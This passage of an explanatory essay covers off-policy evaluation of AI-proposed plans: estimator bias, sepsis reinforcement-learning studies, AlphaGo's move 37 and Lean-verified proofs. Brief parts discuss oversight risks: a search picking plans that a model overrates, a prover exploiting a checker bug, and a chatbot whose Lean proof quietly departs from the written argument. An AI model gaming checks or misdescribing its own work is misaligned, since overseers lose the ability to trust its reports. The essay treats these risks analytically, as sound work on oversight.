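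The error arises because some patients in a record did better under a treatment, by luck, than similar patients usually would, and a learning algorithm tends to choose that treatment for them. A common precaution is *cross-fitting*, in which the analyst fits the outcome model on one part of the data and applies it to another. Here it increased the error in all eight settings, by 16% to 36%. When the model is fitted to the lucky outcomes, its predictions partly reflect them, so the outcomes don't exceed the predictions by much. With cross-fitting, the model predicts ordinary outcomes for these patients, and the doubly robust correction then adds the excess back into the estimate.

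Separating the choice of policy from its evaluation reduced the error by 58% to 92%. The analyst learns a policy on one part of the record, evaluates it on another, and repeats this with the parts exchanged. The result estimates the average value of the policies learned this way, not the value of the policy learned from the whole record. In the two settings where Li compared the result with the value of that whole-record policy, the error still fell by 69% and 89%.

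When used to choose between several policies, plain weighting also favored the one that was easiest to evaluate, picking it up to 2.8 times as often as it was truly the best. An overseer comparing a cautious system with an unconventional one could therefore choose the cautious one simply because the record contains more data about it.

### Records from other places and other models

Unlike the experiments above, those by Natsubori and colleagues include actions that were never taken in any situation. They also include fully deterministic records, in which each kind of patient always got the same treatment.

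Their method borrows records from other hospitals or countries. It groups places with similar average outcomes, reweights the pooled records of the target hospital's group, and uses an outcome model to account for differences between places. The remaining bias is the difference between the model's average error in the group and its error in the target place. Suppose the model predicts a success rate of 0.60 for plan C everywhere, but the other hospitals in the target's group achieved 0.75 with C. The method then raises the estimate for the target hospital to 0.75. If C's true success rate there would be 0.55, the estimate is 0.20 too high, and nobody could detect the error from the target hospital's own records.

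Natsubori and colleagues tested a method that uses records from other places to make up for those the target lacks. They report that it outperformed existing methods on real recommendation data, particularly when the target had few records and many untried actions. Simply pooling all the records introduced bias because it ignored the differences between places.

Text generated by a new AI model is a more common source of new actions. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) estimates how often people would prefer a new model's answers to those of rival models. Human verdicts are available for an older model's answers, and small language models judge the new ones. The method represents texts numerically so that those with similar meanings are close together, then corrects the judges using their errors on nearby answers from the older model.

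The researchers measure coverage by dividing each new example's distance to the nearest recorded example by its distance to the nearest other new example. A ratio near 1 suggests that recorded examples are about as dense around the new examples as the new examples themselves are. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, the ratio was 0.98 and the estimated preference rate was off by 0.01 to 0.05. On RewardBench 2, another set of human preferences, the ratio was between 5.7 and 5.9 and the estimate was off by 0.07 to 0.10.

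The new answers in RewardBench 2 were only slightly farther from the record than those in Chatbot Arena, with an average distance to the nearest recorded example of about 0.95 compared with 0.86. The ratio is about six times as high on RewardBench 2 mostly because its new examples lie close to one another, at an average distance of 0.16 compared with about 0.88 on Chatbot Arena. The errors on RewardBench 2 also varied a lot between runs, which Xiang and colleagues attribute to their use of mixed pools of models. Two collections are too few to show how well the ratio predicts errors in general.

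### When extrapolation failed, and what the record showed

Outcome models did well when they had the relevant features and a flexible enough form. Li replaced a flexible model with progressively cruder ones on three families of simulated data. In one family, where the true relation was strongly curved, the outcome model's typical error rose from 3.6% to 9.9%, making it worse than plain weighting. In the other two, even the crudest model remained the best method or close to it. An analyst who had tested only those two might have concluded that the choice of model hardly matters.

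The doubly robust estimator's error rose only from 3.7% to 4.9% when it used the crude models on the curved data. In the experiments of Sachdeva and colleagues, it got worse as the outcome model did. The two results are compatible because every action in Li's records had some chance of appearing, so the recorded errors could be used to correct the model. This correction isn't possible for an action that was never recorded. Good results for the doubly robust estimator on rare actions therefore don't show that it will work on untried ones.

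The average weight, the effective sample size and the distance ratio all indicate how much an estimate depends on extrapolation, but not whether the extrapolation is right. Even if half of a policy's choices were hidden actions, its estimate could still be accurate if the outcome model happened to predict the results of those actions well.

Li tested whether an outcome model's error in predicting held-out recorded outcomes could identify the settings in which its estimates were unreliable, and it did no better than chance. Predictions can miss because the model is wrong or because individual outcomes are unpredictable, so a correct model of a noisy disease can have larger errors on individual patients than a wrong model of a predictable one. The test used only recorded actions, and the check would have even less information to work with if actions were hidden.

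### Why a hidden action is easier than a new one

Benchmarks favour extrapolation because the hidden actions usually resemble the visible ones. Hiding 81% of the CIFAR10 labels left only about two of the ten available for a typical photograph. Learned policies could still label about 85% of photographs correctly, because the record contained the label "cat" for other photographs, and a network could learn from those what a cat looks like. If the researchers had hidden "cat" for every photograph, a model that treats labels as unrelated categories would have had no recorded successes or failures for that label to learn from. An untried plan like C has the same problem unless someone can describe it in terms of plans that people have used.

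The answers in the study by Xiang and colleagues were new in a stronger sense, because on Chatbot Arena the record covered only answers from Koala-13B, a small model, while the new answers came from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5-Turbo. But the judges could read each new answer and compare it with its rival. The value of a treatment plan depends on what happens to the patient afterwards, so reading the plan reveals less about it.

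How researchers pick the target policy also matters. In most of these experiments, they fix it in advance or derive it from the logging policy, so the outcome model's predictions for hidden actions may be too high or too low. An AI system that searches thousands of plans for the one with the highest predicted outcome is more likely to pick a plan that the model overrates. If 1,000 untried plans were all truly worth 0.50, and the model's predictions for them had random errors with a typical size of 0.10, the highest prediction would be about 0.82.

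A harder benchmark would hide whole groups of related actions, such as all the animal classes in CIFAR10, in every situation and let the system being tested choose among the hidden actions based on their predicted outcomes. Even then, the benchmark could include only actions whose outcomes someone had thought to record.

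## Medical records: AI treatment policies for sepsis

Unlike the experiments above, hospital records provide no true value to check an estimate against. An analyst can judge the estimate only by how much data supports it, whether other methods give similar results, and whether it makes medical sense.

Much of this research concerns sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control* (Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues, 2022) attributes 35% of in-hospital deaths in the United States to sepsis. Doctors give intravenous fluids and, if blood pressure stays too low, *vasopressors*, drugs that raise it by narrowing the blood vessels. A patient is in septic shock when fluids alone no longer maintain blood pressure. According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, more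 than 40% of patients who reach this stage die in hospital, and the right balance between the two treatments is still debated.

Sepsis suits off-policy evaluation because doctors adjust the doses many times during a stay, they often disagree, and electronic records include their choices and the outcomes. One public database, MIMIC-III, covers over 60,000 admissions to intensive care in Boston between 2001 and 2012.

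### The AI Clinician

The best-known system of this kind is the AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues presented in 2018. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes its design. The system learned from 17,083 MIMIC-III patients with sepsis, whose stays the researchers split into four-hour blocks. In each block, it assigns the patient to one of 750 states and suggests a dose of fluid and a dose of vasopressor. Each dose has five levels, for 25 combinations in total. It learned its choices by *reinforcement learning*, a family of methods that look for the sequence of actions with the highest total reward, in this case for survival.

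Komorowski and colleagues used importance weighting to estimate the system's value and reported that it was higher than the doctors'. The system recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given, and survival was best among patients whose actual doses were closest to its recommendations, according to the summary in *Learning dynamic treatment strategies for coronary heart diseases by artificial intelligence*.

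In dose grids like this one, the lowest level is no dose and the other four are ranges of doses that doctors gave. The system can't propose a new drug or any other equivalent of plan C, which nobody had tried. It can propose a dose that doctors rarely gave to a certain kind of patient, or a sequence of familiar doses that hardly any patients received. The sepsis studies are therefore evidence about near violations of positivity, and a newly invented treatment would be harder to evaluate than the policies in them.

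### Twenty-five patients out of 3,855

Komorowski also co-authored *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, a critique of such evaluations that Omer Gottesman and colleagues published the same year. They trained their own policy, similar to the AI Clinician's, on MIMIC-III, with four-hour blocks, 25 dose combinations and 750 states. They then evaluated their policy on 3,855 patients whose records they had held back from training.

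The policy always picks a single action in a given state, so a patient's history keeps a nonzero weight only if the doctors chose the policy's action in every block. On average, 25 of the 3,855 histories met this condition, so the effective sample size was at most 25. Even a policy that always took the doctors' most common action matched only 167 histories.

These few patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 blocks (about 15 hours), compared with 13 blocks for the average patient. If doctors agree with a policy 70% of the time in each block, about 24% of four-block histories match it throughout, but only 1% of 13-block histories do.

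Gottesman and colleagues then compared several estimators on the same policy. Survival scored 100 points and death scored −100, and each block of delay reduced the reward by 5%. With a death rate of 21% and stays of 13 blocks, the doctors' policy had a value of about 0.95¹³ × (79 − 21) = 30.

| Method | Estimate for the learned policy |
|---|---|
| Plain weighting and plain doubly robust | Off by many orders of magnitude from the possible range of −100 to 100 |
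| Outcome model | About 70, although 50 would already mean that nobody died |
| Self-normalised doubly robust | Probably better than the doctors |
| Self-normalised weighting | No clear advantage over the doctors |

The policy's apparent advantage in the self-normalised doubly robust estimate depends on the same outcome model that predicted an impossibly good result. The advantage disappeared without that model.

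The advice was also unstable. In a separate test, the researchers sorted patients into 100 states with a standard clustering method that starts from random values. When they repeated this with new starting values, the resulting policies agreed with the first one on only 26% of decisions. With 200 states, agreement fell to 14%.

They also examined the argument that patients do best when their doses match the policy's recommendations. Deaths were lowest where the recommended and actual doses agreed, and rose as the two diverged, but this was true for their own policy, for one that picked doses at random, and for one that never treated anybody. Sicker patients get higher doses and die more often, so any policy that mostly recommends low doses will tend to match the doses that survivors received. Random picks are mostly low because most of the dose levels in the grid are low, since a few patients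 receive far more than the rest.

Later tests confirmed that the results depend heavily on the method. *Position* (2024) reports more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on a public sepsis data set. Random policies sometimes beat learned ones, depending on how the researchers defined the reward and estimated each policy's value.

### How withholding treatment can score well

Gottesman and colleagues reported two results that make no clinical sense. In their comparison, the policy that never gave fluids or vasopressors scored best under self-normalised weighting. Their learned policies also tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with very high scores on SOFA, a scale of organ failure.

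For example, a hypothetical hospital has 800 patients with mild cases, of whom 40 die, and 200 with severe cases, of whom 80 die even though doctors treat them all. The overall death rate is 12%. A new policy treats patients with mild cases exactly as the doctors do but leaves those with severe cases untreated.

Each mild record gets a weight of 1, because the policy would do the same thing as the doctors. Each severe record gets a weight of 0, because the policy would never have given the recorded treatment. The self-normalised death rate is therefore 40 / 800 = 5%. This leaves out the 80 deaths among severe cases, so the policy seems to prevent more than half of all deaths. If 90% of severe cases would die without treatment, the true death rate under the policy is (40 + 180) / 1,000 = 22%, nearly twice the doctors' rate.

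Refusing treatment to any group with a high death rate has the same effect, so an algorithm that searches for the policy with the best estimate can select one that does this. The average weight of 0.8 does show that a fifth of the patients are missing.

An outcome model can make a similar mistake. In its data, 40% of treated severe cases die, but there are no untreated severe cases. If the model predicts the hospital's average death rate of 12% for untreated severe cases, withholding treatment looks much safer than giving it. Gottesman and colleagues attribute their own policies' advice to this problem, saying that the algorithm chose actions doctors had rarely or never taken over treatments with known poor results.

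If doctors occasionally left a severe case untreated, the estimate would depend on those few patients' outcomes, and those patients may differ from the others in ways the records don't show. Doctors often stop vasopressors because the patient or family has chosen comfort care, and *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) points out that the historical data have no labels for such decisions. Nanayakkara and colleagues found that doctors gave vasopressors only about 40% of the time to patients who later died, and that this share dropped rapidly in the last ten hours of life. Their AI system consistently recommended vasopressors for patients near death. The researchers warn that this difference doesn't mean the doctors were wrong, because the data omit families' decisions to stop treatment.

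Missing patient histories make withholding treatment look better than it is, while unrecorded comfort care makes it look worse. These errors could partly cancel out, but the records don't show by how much. There is also a danger that systems that imitate doctors could learn from comfort care to stop treatment as patients deteriorate.

### OVISS: when to start vasopressin

A larger and more careful study, OVISS, examined only when to add vasopressin to norepinephrine, the usual first vasopressor for patients in septic shock. Doctors disagree about this timing. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used records of 14,453 patients from 232 US hospitals. They trained a reinforcement learning rule on 3,608 patients from California and tested it on other patients from the same hospitals and on 10,217 patients from elsewhere.

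At each hour the rule advises either starting vasopressin or waiting. Limiting the question to when, if ever, to start the drug considerably reduces the overlap problem. Over 120 hours there are only 121 possible plans (one for each starting hour, plus never starting), compared with more than a billion billion when there are 25 choices in each of 13 blocks.

In the external data, the rule recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients, while doctors gave it to 31%. It also recommended starting slightly earlier, at a median of 4 hours after the onset of shock instead of 5, and while patients were on a lower dose of norepinephrine. The self-normalised weighted estimate of the rule's reward was 31 points higher than the doctors' (95% confidence interval 15 to 52). The reward combines survival with blood pressure, organ function and other measures, so the 31 points are not a count of lives saved.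 The odds of death in hospital were also lower when care matched the rule in a given hour than when it didn't, with an odds ratio of 0.81 (0.73 to 0.91).

These results rest on different conditions:

| Result | Depends on overlap? | Depends on no hidden causes? |
|---|---|---|
| Vasopressin advised for 87%, given to 31% | No | No |
| Weighted reward difference of 31 | Yes, over whole stays | Yes |
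| Odds ratio of 0.81 | Yes, but hour by hour | Yes |

The percentages only compare what the rule advised with what doctors did. But the gap between them is a reason to worry about overlap, because the treatment of at least 56% of the patients can't have followed the rule. Of the 2,362 patients for whom the rule advised vasopressin and doctors gave it, only 338 (14%) received it in the recommended hour. The main article reports no effective sample size, so a reader can't tell how many histories the 31 points depend on. In the 628 held-back patients from the Californian hospitals, the difference was 15, with an interval from −48 to 129.

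The odds ratio uses more data because a patient's care can match the rule in some hours and not in others. But it only shows whether matching care was associated with fewer deaths, not how many patients would have survived if doctors had followed the rule throughout.

Its main weakness is hidden causes. An attentive team might start vasopressin early and also do everything else sooner. The files also lacked the source of the infection and the time when doctors brought it under control. The researchers calculated an *E-value*, the smallest strength a hidden cause would need to explain away the association. For common outcomes such as death in septic shock, the usual approximation is

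E-value = r + √(r × (r − 1)), where r = 1 / √(odds ratio)

An odds ratio of 0.81 gives r = 1.11 and the E-value of 1.46 reported in the article. A hidden cause that changed both the chance of matching care and the risk of death by a factor of 1.46 could account for the whole result. For the end of the confidence interval closer to 1, 0.91, the E-value is only 1.27. Hidden causes of this strength seem quite possible in intensive care.

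In further checks, Kalimouttou and colleagues found no clear association between matching the rule and a meaningless outcome, whether a death fell in an odd or even hour, which is reassuring. But the results lost statistical significance when the researchers used two-hour blocks or gave every part of the reward equal weight. When they discounted future rewards more heavily, the odds ratio rose to 0.91, with an interval from 0.79 to 1.11.

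They call for randomised trials before anyone uses the rule at the bedside. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, finds that most of the evidence on using AI to guide fluid treatment is still retrospective.

### An effective sample size of two

More recent systems use language models but still face the overlap problem. Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, trained a language model to imitate doctors' choices among 25 dose combinations. This model generates eight suggestions, and a separate model picks one, mainly by its predicted long-term outcome. Because the suggestions come from a model that imitates doctors, the system's choices stay fairly close to theirs. On a scale from −1 (death) to 1 (survival), the doubly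 robust estimate of the system's average outcome for 500 held-back MIMIC-III patients was 0.21 higher than the doctors', with an interval from 0.09 to 0.30.

The researchers also report that this estimate had an effective sample size of 1.9 out of 500, with a single patient carrying about two-thirds of the total weight. To limit extreme weights, they capped each step's factor at 20 and kept it above 1/20, which changed 47% of the factors. Removing the cap hardly changed the estimate, but both versions rely on the same outcome model.

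For comparison, Pei and colleagues evaluated several policies that don't use a language model:

| Policy | Effective sample size | Steps capped | Doubly robust | Outcome model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate doctors | 2.5 | 0.2% | −0.48 | 0.58 |
| Best of eight imitated choices | 1.5 | 48% | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Highest predicted outcome | 1.1 | 92% | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| Higher predicted outcomes more often | 2.7 | 18% | 1.14 | 0.62 |

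The policy in the first row imitates doctors, so its value should be close to theirs, which was estimated at about 0.67. Its doubly robust estimate is instead −0.48, with an interval from −0.82 to 0.90, and has the opposite sign from the outcome model's estimate. Almost no steps needed capping, but small differences from the doctors' habits multiplied over the stay until almost all the weight fell on a few patients. The estimate of 1.14 in the last row is higher than the value would be if every patient survived.

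With so little effective data, the doubly robust correction comes from about two patients. The language-model system scores higher than the doctors under both methods, but the methods share a model, so their agreement is weak confirmation. Pei and colleagues accept this limit and say their numbers don't identify treatment effects or changes in mortality.

They also cite a 2024 study by Lee and colleagues with an effective sample size of 3.33 out of 2,531 admissions. The problem also occurs outside sepsis and in larger datasets. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), which evaluates AI policies for preventing blood clots after a stroke, reports an effective sample size of 94 out of 44,894 patients, with the largest weight close to a million billion.

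### Advising only where doctors differ

Gottesman and colleagues recommended that researchers consider only actions that doctors had taken often enough to evaluate, and policies similar to existing practice. Researchers have done this in several ways. Nanayakkara and colleagues reduced the 25 dose combinations to 9 so that each would have more data. *Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data* (2026), a study of children on machines that support the heart and lungs, groups similar patients and counts how often doctors took each action in each group. If an action has fewer examples than a set threshold (5, 10 or 15), the policy follows the doctors' usual practice.

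Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, went further and let the AI system decide only where doctors disagreed. They studied 15,653 intensive care stays of patients with low blood pressure, a broader group than sepsis patients. Among 102,844 points in time, they identified 19 kinds of situation in which similar patients had received different treatments, with more than ten patients for each. In these situations, the system chooses no treatment, fluids, vasopressors, or both fluids and vasopressors. It follows the doctors' usual practice everywhere else.

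Each decision that follows the doctors' usual practice multiplies a history's weight by 1, so the weights stay moderate even over long stays. The researchers learned three policies, each with a different reward. Their effective sample sizes were 705, 771 and 785, compared with 1,000 for current practice. Their self-normalised scores were between −0.48 and −0.30, compared with −0.67 for the doctors.

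Even if the effective sample size for a whole policy is 705, a single recommendation may rest on little more than ten patients. Good overlap also doesn't remove hidden causes. In the two situations with the lowest blood pressure, two of the three policies advised no treatment, while doctors were split. Zhang and colleagues suggest that doctors may have seen no way to save some of these patients. If so, the untreated patients differed from the treated ones in a way the data don't fully capture. With only 19 situations, though, a clinician can examine this advice and reject it, which would be much harder with a policy that covers 750 states.

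Keeping a policy close to what doctors already do also limits how much it can improve on their decisions. When Pei and colleagues tested their method at a second hospital, they blended each policy with the doctors' habits until the effective sample size was at least 10% of the number of patients. After this blending, picking the best of eight suggestions no longer raised the estimated value for the version without a language model. The blending may not be the only reason, since this test also used five dose levels instead of 25 combinations.

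AI advice may be weakest in the cases with the best overlap. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, evaluated a system on 6,928 patients from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston database. Using self-normalised weighting, its estimated value was 2.97 points above the doctors' (interval 1.22 to 4.61). In cases where the reasonable treatments varied widely, the estimate was 1.43 points below the doctors' (interval −4.21 to 1.83). The drop relative to other cases was statistically significant.

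The researchers then had five sepsis experts rate every possible treatment in six complex cases. The system's recommendation was optimal in 31.8% of decisions, while doctors without AI advice chose an optimal treatment in 47.1%. This check doesn't depend on overlap, but it measures expert opinion rather than patient outcomes. It also covers only difficult cases, so it doesn't contradict the good overall estimate.

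In the same experiment, doctors who saw the system's recommendation chose an optimal treatment 56.3% of the time, far more often than if they had always followed it. Many changed a poor recommendation to a similar but better treatment. The improvement over doctors without advice was not statistically significant. A hospital that adopts such a system would usually let doctors overrule it, so it needs to evaluate the policy doctors follow after seeing the advice. Records from before the system existed contain no decisions by doctors who had seen its advice.

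## Go and formal proof: new actions with an independent judge

Nobody can replay a patient's stay in intensive care under different advice, so the sepsis studies had to rely on the few histories that happened to match the advice being evaluated. In board games and mathematical proofs, however, researchers can find out how good a new action is without waiting for people to try it.

### Move 37

In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program built by Google's AI company DeepMind, played five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles. After the match, DeepMind wrote on Google's blog that, according to its data, a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game. AlphaGo won that game and won the match 4–1.

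Suppose an overseer had to judge the move using only records of human games. AlphaGo plays it with certainty and the propensity is 0.0001, so the importance weight is 1 / 0.0001 = 10,000. If 100,000 recorded games had reached this position, about ten would have continued with the move. A win rate from ten games has a standard error of about 0.16, so the overseer could not reliably tell a brilliant move from a mediocre one.

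The real record was much worse than that, because this exact position had almost certainly never occurred before. The figure of 1 in 10,000 is a prediction based on other positions. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the *policy network* that AlphaGo used to make such predictions. After training on 30 million positions from an online Go server, the network predicted the expert's move in 57% of new positions. Its softmax output never reaches zero, even for moves that no human would ever play.

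Ten human games would also have measured how well the move worked with human follow-up moves rather than the program's. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) found in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* that professionals' moves matched a superhuman program's first choice about 40% of the time. At that rate, a human would match the program's next ten moves about once in 10,000 games. A human would therefore play move 37 and then those ten moves about once in every 100 million times the position arose.

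### How AlphaGo valued the move

In the two-worlds proof, the record would look the same whether plan C always succeeded or always failed. By contrast, the rules of Go determine who wins after any complete sequence of moves, so the value of a move, given how both sides play afterwards, is fixed even if nobody has ever played it. The difficulty is the amount of calculation, since about 250 legal moves per turn and 150 turns give roughly 10³⁶⁰ possible games.

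AlphaGo therefore explores a small sample of them. At each turn of a simulated game, it picks the move a with the highest total of

Q(s, a) + u(s, a), where u(s, a) is proportional to P(s, a) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here s is the position, N is the number of simulations that have tried the move so far, Q is their average result, and P is the policy network's probability for the move. When a simulation reaches a position that AlphaGo has not yet explored, a second network, the *value network*, predicts the winner, and a faster, cruder policy plays the game to the end, where the rules determine who won. Both results go into Q. After many simulations, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often.

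The human probability P affects only how soon the search tries a move, so a low P delays the search but doesn't ruin the estimate, as a tiny propensity does in importance weighting. If a familiar move has a probability of 0.3, then after 2,999 tries its bonus u is proportional to 0.3 / 3,000 = 0.0001, the same as for an untried move with a probability of 0.0001. If the untried move then does badly, the search soon leaves it alone, but if it does well, its average rises and the search simulates it more. Bailey, in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, points out that move 37 must have had a very high Q to overcome its low probability.

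Human games were also a poor source of data for the value network. When Silver and colleagues trained it on complete human games, its mean squared error was 0.19 on the games it had seen and 0.37 on new ones. Successive positions in a game differ by a single stone and share the same result, so the network memorised results instead of learning to judge positions. The researchers then had a further-trained version of the policy network play against itself and took 30 million positions, each from a different game. Trained on these, the value network had an error of 0.226 on the positions it had seen and 0.234 on new ones.

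Self-play removes the overlap problem because the program is its own logging policy. Each move appears in its record about as often as the program would make it, so every weight is 1. The match was slightly different, because AlphaGo combined this network with search, which made it play better than the network did in training. AlphaGo had started from human games, but a later program, AlphaZero, learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi by practising against itself, as MIT Technology Review's *How AlphaZero has rewritten the rules of game play on its own* (2019) describes.

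AlphaGo's judgement could still be wrong. In the fourth game, Lee played move 78, which DeepMind also gave a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played, and AlphaGo lost. According to IT Brew (2025), the team looked for a bug and found none. A value network can misjudge unusual positions for the same reason that an outcome model can misjudge unusual treatments. But the error became clear the same day, because the rules of Go, not the network, determine who wins.

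Winning the second game doesn't prove that move 37 was good, since AlphaGo might also have won with an ordinary move. One could have the program play 10,000 games from that position with each move, which would measure the difference in win rates with a standard error of at most 0.7 percentage points. A doctor, by contrast, can't return a patient to the same condition to try the other treatment.

### New moves by professional players

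Shin and colleagues used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to judge 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. For each move, KataGo simulated 10,000 patterns of play and compared the player's chance of winning after the actual move with the chance after KataGo's preferred move. The quality score is 100 minus the difference in percentage points, so a move that leaves the player with a 52% chance when 55% was possible scores 97.

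The researchers call a move novel if it is the first in its game to produce a sequence of moves not found in any earlier game in the database. More than half of these moves came before move 10, and 99% of openings were new by move 21. Even ordinary professional games therefore soon differ from every earlier game in the database, at least when compared by their exact sequence of moves.

The table shows average quality relative to other moves before superhuman programs appeared in 2016 and 2017, adjusted for player and move number.

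| Period | Other moves | Novel moves | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before superhuman programs | 0 | −0.608 | −0.608 |
| After | 0.598 | 0.505 | −0.093 |

Before these programs, novel moves left players with a chance of winning about 0.6 percentage points lower than other moves did. Afterwards, both kinds improved, but novel moves improved by 0.515 points more, closing about 85% of the gap. Scientific American's *AI’s Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing* reported that novel moves then contributed more to decision quality than known ones. Novel moves did improve more, but they still scored slightly lower than known ones.

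The comparison is rough. Only one move per game counts as novel, so the "other moves" include many later ones played in positions that were just as new. The scores are also KataGo's estimates, which might favour players who have learned to play as programs do. But quality rose even among moves that differed from KataGo's choice. Adding 600,000 computer-generated moves to the earlier record hardly changed the rise in novelty, so players were not simply copying new openings from programs. Shin and colleagues leave open whether the novelty caused the improvement.

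An overseer in 2015 with these scores for earlier human novelties would have expected a new move to be slightly worse than usual. Within a few years, that expectation had become much less accurate, apparently because players had a new source of ideas. This suggests that the results of past human experiments are a poor guide to an AI system's new plans, though that conclusion goes beyond the study, which scores only human moves.

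Go also weakens the earlier inference that an action experts rejected is probably bad. Some moves that players had learned to avoid were good. DeepMind wrote on Google's blog that AlphaGo could find solutions that people "have been trained not to play" as well as ones they would not consider.

### Proofs that software can check

A proof is valid if every step follows from what comes before, whether or not anyone has written a similar proof. Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians can write a proof as code. Its *kernel*, the part that checks the proof, accepts it only if each step follows by fixed rules of logic.

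AI systems produced several major proofs of this kind in 2026. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a group of about 10,000 AI agents solved a problem about the equations for fluid flow that had been open for roughly 90 years. They showed that a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force can speed up without limit in a finite time. The agents took about 88 hours, and another model took 17 more to write and verify the proof in Lean.

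In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had developed with the AI model Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and dates from 1859. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, which would take more than six months to read at one line per second without a break. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed "full confidence" that it was correct. (Mathlib is a shared library of definitions and theorems written in Lean.)

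A record of past attempts would have been misleading for judging this proof. Every earlier attempt to prove the Riemann Hypothesis had failed, so an outcome model fitted to them would have predicted that the new one would fail too. Lean can check the proof without such a record, because whether a step follows logically doesn't depend on who wrote it or how earlier attempts turned out.

A checker could contain a mistake, and a system that searches for any proof the checker will accept might find that mistake instead of a valid proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities therefore ran several independent checkers written in different programming languages. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two of these have been formally proven never to accept an incorrect proof. The volunteers ran the checks on an exported copy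 of the proof so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

### What the checker leaves open

Lean confirms that the code proves the statement written in it, but not that this is the statement mathematicians care about. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes this second question as the crucial check that people must still make. For example, the official Navier–Stokes problem requires the force on the fluid to be smooth, and earlier researchers had found singularities in related equations with forces that were not smooth. If someone left the smoothness condition out of the Lean statement, the software would accept a solution to an easier problem.

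One protection is to use a statement that someone other than the prover wrote. For the Riemann Hypothesis, Mathlib already contained a statement that experts had examined. The communities put it in a separate file and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. For the fluid problem, Google DeepMind's *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation* gives Lean versions of the four official statements, and proving any one of them would settle the problem.

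A proof's written explanation may also differ from its code. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a faulty argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument wrongly factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is negative at x = 0. When asked to write this argument in Lean, the chatbot instead used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof.

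They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's fluid proof. In one place, the paper claims a bound that uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean result needs five and is therefore weaker. Bastounis and colleagues claim only that the Lean code doesn't verify the written proof, not that the proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. An overseer who has confirmed an AI system's result in Lean still can't rely on the system's explanation of why it's true.

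Mathematicians also want a valid proof to explain why the result is true, and Lean can't score how well it does that. In Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard says of the Riemann Hypothesis, "We really wanted to know why it was true." Alpöge admitted that he was not yet expert in the parts of the proof Claude had worked out.

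A checker also can't help people who don't have the proof. In October, OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is mathematically sound in the sense required by another famous open problem. It kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that month, and Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that many of the proofs, but not all, have Lean versions, so mathematicians have to judge the others by reading them.

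### Plans without exact rules

Move 37 had no precedent in any human record, yet people could test it by playing on. A proof of the Riemann Hypothesis would also be new, and people could check it line by line. An action's value can therefore be knowable even if no one has tried it before. These actions are testable because Go and formal proof have exact rules, while most plans in medicine, business or government have no such rules to determine their results.

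A hospital could build a simulator and let an AI system practise on it, but the simulated effect of plan C would have to come from an outcome model or an assumption. If the simulator assumes that C works for 90% of patients, a million simulated patients will give a success rate of about 90%, with a standard error of 0.03 percentage points, even if the true rate is 30%. In Go, the final result can't be wrong in this way because a simulated game follows the same rules as a real one.

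As with structural models, some simulators are more trustworthy than others. An engineer simulating a new bridge can rely on physics that people have tested on many other structures, while someone simulating a new tax has to assume how voters will respond.

Software can also check parts of a plan, even if nobody has proposed anything similar. It can confirm that a hospital schedule never puts a nurse on two wards at once, or that a pricing plan stays below a legal limit. But it can't determine whether patients will recover sooner under the schedule or whether customers will accept the prices. A formal checker for those questions would need an exact description of how patients and customers respond, which is the missing information.

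## Forecasts of untried options that were later checked

Where no exact rules determine a plan's result, the only way to find out how the plan works is to try it. Occasionally somebody forecasts the result first. These cases are the most relevant to whether we can learn an untried plan's value from history. The forecaster had no recorded outcomes for the option, and the record fitted many possible worlds, as in the two-worlds proof. The forecaster relied on an assumption to choose among them, and the trial later showed which world was real and whether the forecast was right.

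A single accurate forecast shows that the results of an untried option can be predicted, but an overseer's trust in the next forecast should depend on how often similar ones failed.

### Scoring a railway that had no passengers

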